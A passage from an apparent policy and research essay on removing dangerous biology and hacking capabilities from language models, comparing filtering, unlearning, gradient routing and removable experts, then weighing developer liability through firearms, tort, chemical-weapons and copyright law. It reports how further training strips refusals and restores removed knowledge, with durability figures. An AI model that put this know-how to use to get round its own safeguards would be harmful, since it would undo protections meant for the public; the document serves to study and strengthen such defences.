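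Filtering also discards useful text. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the main training set. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the second-stage classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The filtered models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. They scored no better than chance on the strictest biology test, and about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. They remained substantially resistant to relearning the filtered material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added to a finished model could withstand. Further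 training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of harmful text.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should take more expertise to assemble. But they say nobody yet understands how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to how well it works.

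A filtered model can also use hazardous material supplied in its prompt. When the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and showed the model the relevant abstract with each one, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the passage can read it without a model. That is reassuring if the model only repeats the passage, but less so if it could combine twenty papers and work out why an experiment failed. Their small models were too weak to test this.

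Filtering training data seems better suited to removing knowledge than behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when a capability requires precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents; a model doesn't need such facts to be rude.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the lost capability came back.

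### Why estimates of durability differ so much

Studies of filtering disagree about how much further training it withstands:

| Study | What the filter removed | Weights in the model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to biological threats | 6.9 billion | Still resistant at about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles from Wikipedia | 254 million | Caught up after 85 to 92 million tokens |
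| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Caught up after 0.1 million tokens |

The last figure, from Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), is about 3,000 times smaller than the first. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. The other two studies measured how well it predicted text on the subject and stopped when it matched a model trained on all the data. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the settings that reached that point fastest. Their models were trained on educational web pages but tested on medical journal articles, so some of the quick improvement may have come from learning how such articles are written.

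The finding that filtering withstands 300 million tokens applies to one set of models, one subject and one test. That doesn't make the low figure wrong, but a developer that wants to rely on filtering has to measure the durability of its own model.

Glarou and Jaggi also improved on filtering. They left out the medical documents, but every 50 training steps they used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This is gradient ascent, the method that ruined finished models in the Shanghai tests. It did much less damage during training, perhaps because the model could recover its other abilities over the next 50 steps. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text it had originally trained on.

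A filter can also be more precise, removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The word-level models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it.

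### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering requires finding nearly all the hazardous documents. It also leaves the developer with only a weaker model, although approved researchers may need the full one. Another approach is to train the model on all the data but confine the hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues showed how to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. Normally every training example can change every weight, but with gradient routing the developer blocks some of these changes depending on what the example is about.

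Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer and sort the training text into three groups:

- Text on the hazardous subject can change only the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly on other subjects trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Text that nobody has confidently labelled can change everything.

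After training, the method sets the weights in the reserved part to zero. It handles the unlabelled group better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has specialised in biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that part too, so zeroing the weights removes most of what the model learned from the article. If a filter misses the same article, training on it changes the whole model.

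In a test on Wikipedia, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering was equally durable, so the method's advantage over it is in coping with imperfect labels. The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere developed a modular training method for access control that uses the same idea, with a removable block for each subject. When they trained their models on text from the missing subject, the modular model resisted recovery about as well as a filtered model, whereas the same training mostly reversed an unlearning method. For five versions, modular training took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. The researchers don't know whether the separation survives instruction training, the later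 stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, hasn't used the method in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

All of these methods require training a new model. Jin and colleagues tried to separate the knowledge in existing models, at a much larger scale. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains the router to send hazardous text to them, and gradually moves the hazardous knowledge into them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

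On Qwen3.5, the biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, the biology score had risen only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU alone.

The 42.8% is too optimistic for a published model, because the researchers got it by putting the extra experts back, training the complete model and deleting the experts again. A person who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The researchers also trained the stripped version directly, using ordinary training that wasn't meant to recover the knowledge. Its biology score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it had scored after they deleted the experts but before they applied RMU. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, with 64.6% after training and 64.3% before RMU, but Gemma 4 stayed well below its earlier score. On two of the three models, deleting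 the experts seems to have had a lasting effect, while the effect of RMU wore off.

### Does biology separate more cleanly than hacking?

Entanglement is the degree to which a harmful capability depends on the same knowledge and skill as useful ones. Removing an entangled capability also damages related abilities. Proud and Fram encountered this problem when they tried to delete a model's ability to program in Perl while keeping its ability to program in Python and Bash.

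Changing one layer of the network removed enough of the model's Perl ability without too much damage in all five attempts. But training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost. Changing every layer was harder to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps. In three of five further attempts, the model's Bash ability was damaged too much before the researchers reached their target for Perl. They then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep, but all five new attempts failed in the same way.

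A reasonable guess is that cyber-offence is like Perl, while dangerous biology is more like a list of facts. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, but knowledge about a particular pathogen may appear in only a few specialist papers that a model can do without.

The Shanghai results contradict this less than they first seem to, because most of the loss from removing biology was in nearby subjects. Removing biology with REX lowered the three models' MMLU scores by 4.0 to 5.6 points, while removing cybersecurity lowered them by only 0.9 to 2.4. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline from removing biology.

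But none of the general tests required the models to write a working program, so damage to programming could easily have gone unnoticed. Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after the removal of cybersecurity, which hints at wider damage, although later training recovered most of the loss. The models also had less cybersecurity knowledge to remove. Before the removal, Qwen3.5 scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 83.2% on biology. Above all, those questions test what a model knows about hacking, not whether it can break into computer systems. Roland and colleagues likewise trained their cybersecurity block on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers.

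A better experiment would remove a model's ability to exploit software flaws and then check whether it could still find and repair them. Until someone runs that experiment, the Perl experiments are the closest evidence, and they suggest that the removal would be difficult.

Biology isn't perfectly separable either. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in biology exam scores when they removed medicine. Glarou and Jaggi used a finer measure, the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, and found that ordinary document filtering harmed biology about a third as much as medicine in their largest model. Mythos 5's success at predicting how viral shells assemble suggests that more capable models may also work out some of what a filter removed. Specific facts about pathogens are probably easier to remove than hacking skill, but the ability to troubleshoot an unfamiliar experiment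 may be as hard to separate from ordinary biology as hacking is from programming.

### What happens as models grow

In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the gap between what a model did with its refusals and what it could do without them grew with model size. Among the Llama models, knowledge of hazardous biology rose from about 55% at 1 billion weights to about 85% at 405 billion, while effective dangerous capability with safeguards in place stayed below 0.05 at most sizes. A tester who looked only at the released versions would have seen almost no change, even though the largest model would have been far more useful to someone who removed its refusals. The pattern also held for the Qwen models, but two families are not enough to show that it is general.

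Filtering, by contrast, has a greater effect on larger models, at least before anyone attacks them. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, the larger the model, the further the filtered version fell behind an unfiltered one on the subject that was filtered out. Roland and colleagues, who tested models with up to 5 billion weights, suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which filtering doesn't prevent. Larger models gain more from specialist text, so removing it affects them more.

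That doesn't necessarily make larger filtered models harder to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up, and their largest, with nine times as many weights, needed 0.10 million. The number of tokens needed rose with model size only when they added active suppression, going from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. Larger models may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. All of this evidence comes from small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

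The durability figures in the table come from different tests, so they give a rough ranking of the methods, not exact ratios between them.

| Method | What it changes | Cost to useful ability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Whether the model answers | Some refusals of harmless requests | Low: compliance rose from under 5% to as much as 95% once safeguards were gone |
| Unlearning (RMU) | How the model represents hazardous text | Small to moderate, depending on the model | Low: 64% to 97% of the lost biology score returned after ordinary training |
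| Tamper-resistant training | How easily further training restores the knowledge | Can reduce fluency and unrelated abilities | Usually several hundred steps or fewer; depends heavily on the test |
| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | None seen on general tests; some loss in neighbouring subjects | From 0.1 million tokens to more than 300 million, depending on the study |
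| Filtering with suppression | What the model learns, plus repeated pushes away from the subject | Small general loss; more in neighbouring subjects | About 20 times that of filtering alone at 1 billion weights |
| Selective masking and modular training | Where the model stores the knowledge | Small; about 6% more computing for selective masking | About the same as filtering |
| Removable experts (REX) | Where an existing model stores the knowledge | 4 to 6 MMLU points for biology, 1 to 2 for cybersecurity | Partial: Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32% to 63% when the stripped model had ordinary training |

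## What difficulty of removal does and does not justify

People who call a dangerous capability "hard to remove" may mean any of three difficulties. A developer may be unable to remove the capability without ruining useful ones. An attacker may struggle to remove a safeguard, such as Model B's refusals. Or an attacker may struggle to restore a capability that the developer removed or left out, as in Model C.

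These difficulties vary independently. The unlearning method RMU, for example, left one model's general knowledge almost intact, but ordinary training soon undid most of the removal.

They also bear on different conclusions. Whether a developer should have removed a capability depends partly on how hard that was to do. How much protection a model's refusals give depends on how hard they are to strip out. Whether Model C is much safer than Model B depends on how hard it is to train the missing skill into C. Confusing these makes four inferences look stronger than they are:

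- Nobody can remove the capability, so we should judge the model as if it had no protection.
- The developer can't remove the capability, so nobody can blame the developer for its presence.
- The capability is hard to remove because useful abilities rest on it, so its presence is not a defect.
- The capability was cheap to remove, so leaving it in was careless.

### Judging a model as if it had no protection

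If nobody can remove Model A's skill at troubleshooting pathogen work, its filters and account checks still protect against misuse, because they don't depend on removing the skill. Similarly, a hospital keeps morphine in a locked cabinet because it can't make the drug harmless.

The inference also needs the premise that the safeguards will fail against the people who get the model. This is largely true for Model B, since an attacker can easily train the refusals away. But B's refusals would be just as weak if its developer could have removed the capability in an afternoon and had not done so. Tse and colleagues are right to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, but the reason is that the safeguard is easy to remove, not that the capability is hard to remove.

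The corresponding mistake with Model C is to treat it as if it had the skill because somebody could train the skill in. By that standard, almost every large open model would count as dangerous, since someone with enough data and money could teach it nearly anything. A sensible standard has to depend on how much work the training would take.

### Rifles that can be "readily restored"

American courts have faced a similar problem with guns. Federal law counts a weapon as a machine gun if it "can be readily restored" to automatic fire, meaning more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. In *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rifle built from a military M-14. The military had cut the M-14's frame in half with a torch. A dealer then welded the halves together and altered the rifle so that it no longer fired automatically.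 The owner's expert accepted that someone could restore automatic fire in about two hours with ordinary tools and a welder. The court held that the rifle was a machine gun and, because the owner had not registered it, let the government keep it.

Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had already reached the same result for a similar rifle in *United States v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle* (2006), assuming the work would take six hours. The majority drew eight factors from earlier cases: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, the extent of the changes, and whether the work would damage the weapon. It contrasted the rifle with guns from a museum collection that another court had found not readily restorable. Restoring those guns required an expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000, and parts that were unavailable in the United States. The work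 could also have destroyed the guns or made them dangerous to the shooter.

By these factors, Model B is easy to convert to harmful use, but Model C is a harder case. An attacker mostly lacks a good collection of the hazardous text that the developer left out of the training data, which is the equivalent of spare parts. Time and equipment were not the main obstacles in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models.

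Any such standard has unclear cases. Judge Griffin, who dissented in the Sixth Circuit case, thought calling a four-to-six-hour job quick and easy defied common sense. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule covering kits for assembling guns at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that seven justices agreed that at least some kits "may readily be converted" into working weapons. According to SCOTUSblog, one kit took perhaps half an hour to assemble, and the Court compared the work with converting a starter gun, which the statute names. Justice Gorsuch admitted that not every kit would qualify and, in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap remains.

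The Court used the starter gun as a benchmark, and evaluators could use one too. They could compare the work of training the skill into Model C with that of training it into another open model that is already available. If C saves the attacker no effort, publishing it adds little danger of this kind.

Firearms law is only an analogy for AI, and it is imperfect in two ways. A gunsmith has to convert each rifle separately, whereas one team can convert a model for everyone. The Sixth Circuit also judged effort relative to the object, so ten hours and $500 would probably count as a ready restoration for a car but not for a skateboard. By that reasoning, $1 million of further training would look minor for a model that cost $100 million to make. It would still stop an attacker who didn't have $1 million, so a risk estimate should compare the cost with attackers' budgets.

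### What imperfect removal is worth

Removing a harmful skill can reduce expected deaths even if some attackers can restore it. In the earlier invented example, ten would-be attackers with Model B added 9,000 expected deaths, or 900 each. Suppose the developer removes the skill, and restoring it costs enough to stop six of them. The other four still add 3,600 expected deaths, but the removal averts 5,400.

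The benefit depends on which attackers give up. In another earlier example, nine people acting alone added a combined 0.0009 expected attacks, while one trained group added 0.01. Stopping six of the nine would avert less than 6% of the expected attacks, because the group causes most of the danger. The group is also best able to pay for restoration. The benefit can disappear if one of the four remaining attackers uploads a restored copy, because the other six can then download it and are only delayed.

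By the same arithmetic, Model B's refusals avert 900 expected deaths if one attacker in ten can't remove them and never finds a copy without them. Treating an open model "as if it had no protection" is therefore a reasonable approximation, but not exact.

Liability rules can discourage partial measures, because a company that removed most of a dangerous capability could end up worse off than one that never tried. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes a "perfection tax" that arises because developers usually state a safeguard's aim as an outcome, such as filtering out harmful content. Any harm that gets through can then count as a malfunction, which makes the developer liable however careful it was.

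Geistfeld would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That test seems reasonable for a customer who relies on a filter, but the victims of a pandemic may not be customers or even have heard of the model. For them, it makes more sense to ask how much danger the developer could have prevented, and what it would have had to spend or give up to do so.

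### When leaving a capability in was careless

American courts have a well-known way of making that comparison. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. It sank with its cargo of flour. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the losses from the sinking. Hand put the reasoning as a formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

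*B < P × L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. The modern statement of negligence quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* uses the same three factors. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, the right comparison is between its burden and the reduction in *P × L*.

Suppose that removing the pathogen skill from Model B would cost $200 million, including the value of any useful abilities lost. Removal would avert 5,400 expected deaths, which is worth $5.4 billion at the earlier figure of $1 million a death. The developer should therefore have removed the skill, even if doing so had cost $4 billion. This means a developer can be careless for omitting an expensive precaution.

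Developers aren't always obliged to take a cheap precaution either. An unlearning run might cost only $100,000 but prevent no harm, because ordinary fine-tuning undoes it or because attackers already have an equally capable model. So failing to remove a capability that was cheap to remove is careless only if removal would have reduced the expected harm by more than it cost and the developer had reason to know this.

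The burden of removal also depends on timing. Filtering training data takes much less work while a developer is still choosing the data than after the model is finished, when it means retraining. A developer that could have foreseen the danger at the start can't fairly use the burden of retraining as an excuse.

Doing what other developers do is not a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that US courts look to reasonable practice rather than merely common practice. Hand's opinion mentions an 1843 case in which a court held a schooner liable after it broke loose with nobody aboard, although leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's formula to AI and argues that easily circumvented safeguards are an unreasonable choice when more robust ones were feasible. For open models, this argument helps the victim only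 if a lasting safeguard was feasible.

Product law has a similar test. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) explain that they wrote this test as a plain-language version of Hand's formula. They found that the great majority of American courts in effect require victims to show such an alternative, although some courts still frame the test around consumers' expectations.

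Model C is the obvious alternative to Model B and, as described, is just as good at ordinary biology. If a developer could have built C, B looks defective. A victim would have to prove that C was feasible, and evidence from filtered models with a few billion weights may not be enough for a model hundreds of times larger. The victim would also have to show that C would have prevented or reduced the harm, which it probably wouldn't have if the attacker could have restored the skill in an afternoon. The difficulty of restoring a capability therefore helps decide whether the developer was wrong to leave it in.

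In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable, partly because it takes better account of an activity's benefits to others. But liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, so Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

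### When useful abilities rest on the capability

Suppose instead that a model's skill at exploiting software flaws is inseparable from its skill at finding and repairing them. Product law gives considerable support to the inference that the exploiting skill is not a defect. Twerski and Henderson distinguish a marginal comparison, which sets a product against a safer version of it, from an aggregate one, which weighs all the risks of a whole category against all its benefits. They say American courts have made only the marginal comparison. Alcoholic drinks cause great harm, but removing the alcohol would also make them useless to people who don't abuse them. Similarly, a New York court dismissed a claim that the maker of ordinary cigarettes should have sold "light" ones, because the light ones were not a substitute.

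By analogy, a version of the model that is bad at both attack and repair is not a reasonable alternative for people who want repairs. This argument holds only if the two skills really do depend on each other, which a developer shouldn't simply assume. The Perl experiments make this dependence plausible but don't establish it. In biology, difficulty of removal may excuse leaving in the ability to troubleshoot experiments, but not specific facts about a pathogen, which are probably easier to remove.

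"Not a defect" means only that the developer didn't choose a worse design when a better one was available. The product may still be too dangerous for some people to have. Twerski and Henderson say that courts refuse to condemn whole categories of products mainly because they think legislatures should make such decisions. A legislature can accept that whisky is not defective and still forbid selling it to children.

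The two law professors also note that the Restatement's drafters left room for an exception. Courts might find a product defective even if it had no safer alternative, provided it was dangerous enough and had very little social value. No court relied on this exception in the next ten years. Model B would be a poor first case for it, since most of what the model does is useful.

### The developer who cannot remove it

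A developer that has tried every reasonable method of removing the capability and failed is in a better moral position than one that never tried. Perhaps nobody can blame that developer for the capability's presence, but it can still decide not to publish the weights.

American law has a doctrine for products that nobody knows how to make safe. Comment k to an earlier Restatement, reprinted in the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User*, calls them "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine. The vaccine quite often had serious side effects, but selling it was justified because rabies was invariably fatal. The seller of such a product escapes strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but only if the product is useful, its risk appears reasonable, and the seller prepares it properly and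 gives any necessary warning. The drafters added that many such drugs are legally available only to physicians or on prescription.

States apply the doctrine somewhat differently. According to JD Supra's summary of Arkansas law, a product is unavoidably unsafe only if no feasible alternative design would achieve its purpose at less risk. A New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Unavoidably unsafe products*, still requires weighing such a product's dangers against its benefits. If a developer could have built Model C, Model B fails the Arkansas test. If nobody could have built Model C, Model B may qualify as unavoidably unsafe, but the benefits of publishing it must still justify the danger.

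Whether a harmful capability can be removed depends on how much expense and lost usefulness is too much. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), though it decided the case on the wording of a vaccine statute. The majority noted that a manufacturer could always avoid a side effect by making a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient. The dissenting justices would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible design eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. The majority objected that nobody knew how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much. In the same way, a developer could always remove a model's dangerous biology knowledge by removing all its biology knowledge. Anyone who says that a capability can't be removed is really saying that removal would be too expensive or sacrifice too much usefulness,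 and should estimate the expense and the loss.

The rabies comparison also favours Model B more than it should. A doctor can explain the vaccine's risk to a patient, who accepts it in return for protection from a deadly disease. Most of the danger from Model B falls on strangers who didn't agree to it. Warning users about the pathogen skill wouldn't protect those strangers, and it might help an attacker choose which model to download. The prescription requirement is the more useful part of the comparison because it resembles the controlled access to Model A.

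Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, supports open weights but reaches a similar view of responsibility. Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controls, so users answer for deliberate misuse and the developer answers for its decisions about training and release. Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Neither condition is about whether the developer could have removed the capability. That seems right, since a sincere effort at removal doesn't make the published model safer.

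Giving the model away doesn't change this responsibility much. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares special treatment for open-source developers to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. Choi argues that the public benefits of a donation, though real, don't remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

How far a developer's responsibility should extend after someone modifies a published model is harder to decide. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a proposed template for state laws, would shift responsibility to a third party who substantially altered a model in a way that caused the harm, unless the developer knew, or should have known, that the release would enable the change. Model B's developer would therefore remain responsible after someone stripped out the model's refusals. But a developer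 that publishes weights knows that people can train them on almost anything, so Model C's developer could also remain responsible after an expensive restoration. A test like the one for rifles would fit better, because it would distinguish changes that take an afternoon from those that require a major scientific project.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes much more protection for developers. Developers that joined its scheme could receive immunity from tort claims over users' misuse, or at least a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. If a developer couldn't remove a capability, the presumption is easier to defend than full immunity, because a victim could still challenge the decision to publish the model. Full immunity would prevent that challenge, even if the developer knew its safeguards wouldn't last.

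Declining to publish a model has drawbacks too, but it needn't be permanent. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories commit to releasing capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get legal protection to cooperate on security. Under such an arrangement, a developer that can't yet remove a capability could delay releasing the weights while it works on removal or others improve their defences.

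### Two models with the same danger

Suppose two new models have the same pathogen skill, equally weak refusals and the same ten million expected users. The first model's developer can remove the skill with little damage to the rest of the model. In the second, the skill is entangled with much of what the model knows about biology. If both developers publish their models unchanged, the models are equally dangerous, because an attacker gets the same help from either.

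The two models may still call for different responses. In the invented figures below, each option's score is the lives that the model's useful abilities are expected to save, minus the deaths the model is expected to add. Cleaning either model stops six of the ten attackers, but cleaning the entangled one destroys most of its benefits.

| What the developer does | Model that is easy to clean | Entangled model |
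|---|---|---|
| Publishes it unchanged | 12,000 − 9,000 = 3,000 | 12,000 − 9,000 = 3,000 |
| Removes the skill, then publishes | 11,800 − 3,600 = 8,200 | 4,000 − 3,600 = 400 |
| Keeps the weights and offers controlled access | 8,000 − 1,000 = 7,000 | 8,000 − 1,000 = 7,000 |
| Withholds it entirely | 0 | 0 |

The first developer should clean its model and publish it, while the second should keep the weights private and offer controlled access. If controlled access reached so few people that it saved only 3,500 lives, its score would fall to 2,500, and publishing the entangled model unchanged would be better. Difficulty of removal makes cleaning the model a worse option, but the best of the other options depends on their benefits and harms.

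In the current table, the developer of the entangled model faces the tighter restriction, although it has done nothing careless. A restriction on release needn't be a punishment, though this one may seem unfair. The developer of the easily cleaned model would deserve more blame if it published the model unchanged, because it had a much better option.

Removing a harmful capability does little good once a model is public, because attackers can keep copies of the original. A regulator that wants developers to use removal methods therefore has to ask about them before release. It also has to be careful about accepting entanglement as an excuse, because exempting entangled models from scrutiny would give developers less reason to look for ways to separate harmful skills from useful ones. Making open release easier for models that have had a harmful capability removed would encourage that work.

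## Where laws have drawn the line

A regulator who wants to regulate a cleaned model less strictly than an uncleaned one needs a legal trigger, a fact that creates a duty for someone. Lawmakers have based triggers on what a thing can do, what its maker or holder intends, what someone does with it, and the size of the company behind it. The choice of trigger doesn't determine how severe the legal consequences are. Some very broad triggers in AI law have led only to reporting requirements, while narrow ones in other areas of law lead to prison.

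### Chemicals with peaceful uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by purpose because industry needs some of the same poisons that armies have used. Chemical companies make phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in bulk, for example, and both have been used as weapons. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI models.

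The criterion covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. It also covers chlorine, which isn't on any of the treaty's lists because water companies and factories depend on it. An army that fills shells with chlorine still breaks the treaty. Quantity is evidence of intent, because a laboratory may have a few grams of sarin to test gas masks but would have no innocent reason to have a few tonnes.

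The treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin and VX that have little or no peaceful use, and governments may allow only limited quantities for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk and have some small-scale uses. Governments must declare production above 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals, which include phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, and above 1 kilogram a year for BZ, an incapacitating agent on Schedule 2. These duties apply even if the producer's intentions are peaceful.

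The treaty thus forbids chemicals based on their intended use and monitors them based on how dangerous and useful they are. A similar scheme for AI could require tests of any model with a serious pathogen skill but punish only people who intend to use that skill. Model B as a whole resembles phosgene because most of what it does is useful, though its pathogen skill alone might belong closer to Schedule 1.

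Inspectors can compare a chemical factory's output with what its customers need, but quantity is not a useful check on AI models, because one copy of a model's weights is enough to make any number of others. Biological weapons pose the same problem, since a small sample of a bacterium can grow into a large stock. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also uses the general-purpose criterion, but it has no schedules and no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme while a party to it. Even a sound rule about purpose can do little if nobody can find out what people are doing.

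### Video recorders and file sharing

American copyright law gives makers of dual-use products more protection. Two film studios sued Sony because customers used its Betamax home video recorder to copy the studios' work. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Most owners recorded broadcasts to watch later, which the majority considered lawful, and Sony had no continuing contact with them after the sale. The Court held that selling copying equipment doesn't make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

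This standard protects a product that can be used lawfully, even if it is just as capable of unlawful use. Model B's developer would easily escape liability under it, because biologists have so many lawful uses for the model.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added a rule about the maker's purpose. Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software, and an expert for the film and music companies found that about 90% of the files available were copyrighted. The Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a product to promote copyright infringement, as shown by what it says or does. The two companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service known for illegal copying. They earned more from advertising as use increased, and they hadn't tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court said the lack of a filter wouldn't be enough by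 itself to make them liable.

Grokster's test covers the uses a developer promotes, not every use it knowingly makes possible. A similar rule for AI would apply to a developer that advertised Model B as a way to get help with pathogens. It wouldn't apply to the hypothetical company that published Model B knowing that the model's refusals would fail, because that company wanted honest customers.

Copyright infringement is closer to the earlier fraud example than to a pandemic, because it causes many small losses that courts can learn from. The two cases give a good reason not to hold developers liable for every ordinary misuse, but they don't show that a developer should be free to publish any capability with enough lawful uses.

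### A tool made for one crime

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, goes further than Grokster by creating an offence that requires no crime by a user. The offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The tool can be a program or electronic data, a definition broad enough to include a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

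This rule covers a harmful capability even if nobody has used it, but only if somebody "made or adapted" the model for that harm. If someone fine-tunes an open image model on abuse images, the result falls within the offence before it has produced anything. The original model probably doesn't, even if a determined user could get such images out of it, because its developer made it for drawing pictures in general. By the same logic, a version of Model B trained specifically to help with pathogen weapons could be illegal to possess while Model B itself remained legal.

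The severe response is easy to defend because such a tool has essentially no legitimate use. Most dangerous skills in biology and computer security are harder cases. A program that exploits software flaws may belong to a criminal or to a company that tests a bank's defences, so a ban on possessing such programs would need exceptions.

The government also found that laws against harmful acts can obstruct testing. Creating an abuse image is a crime even if the person only wants to know whether a model can make one. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child-safety organisations, check models for this ability. The offence for specialised tools would not cover general-purpose models, so testers needed a legal way to find out how capable those models were of producing abuse images.

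### Counting the capability behind the safeguards

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. Examples of these tasks included making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

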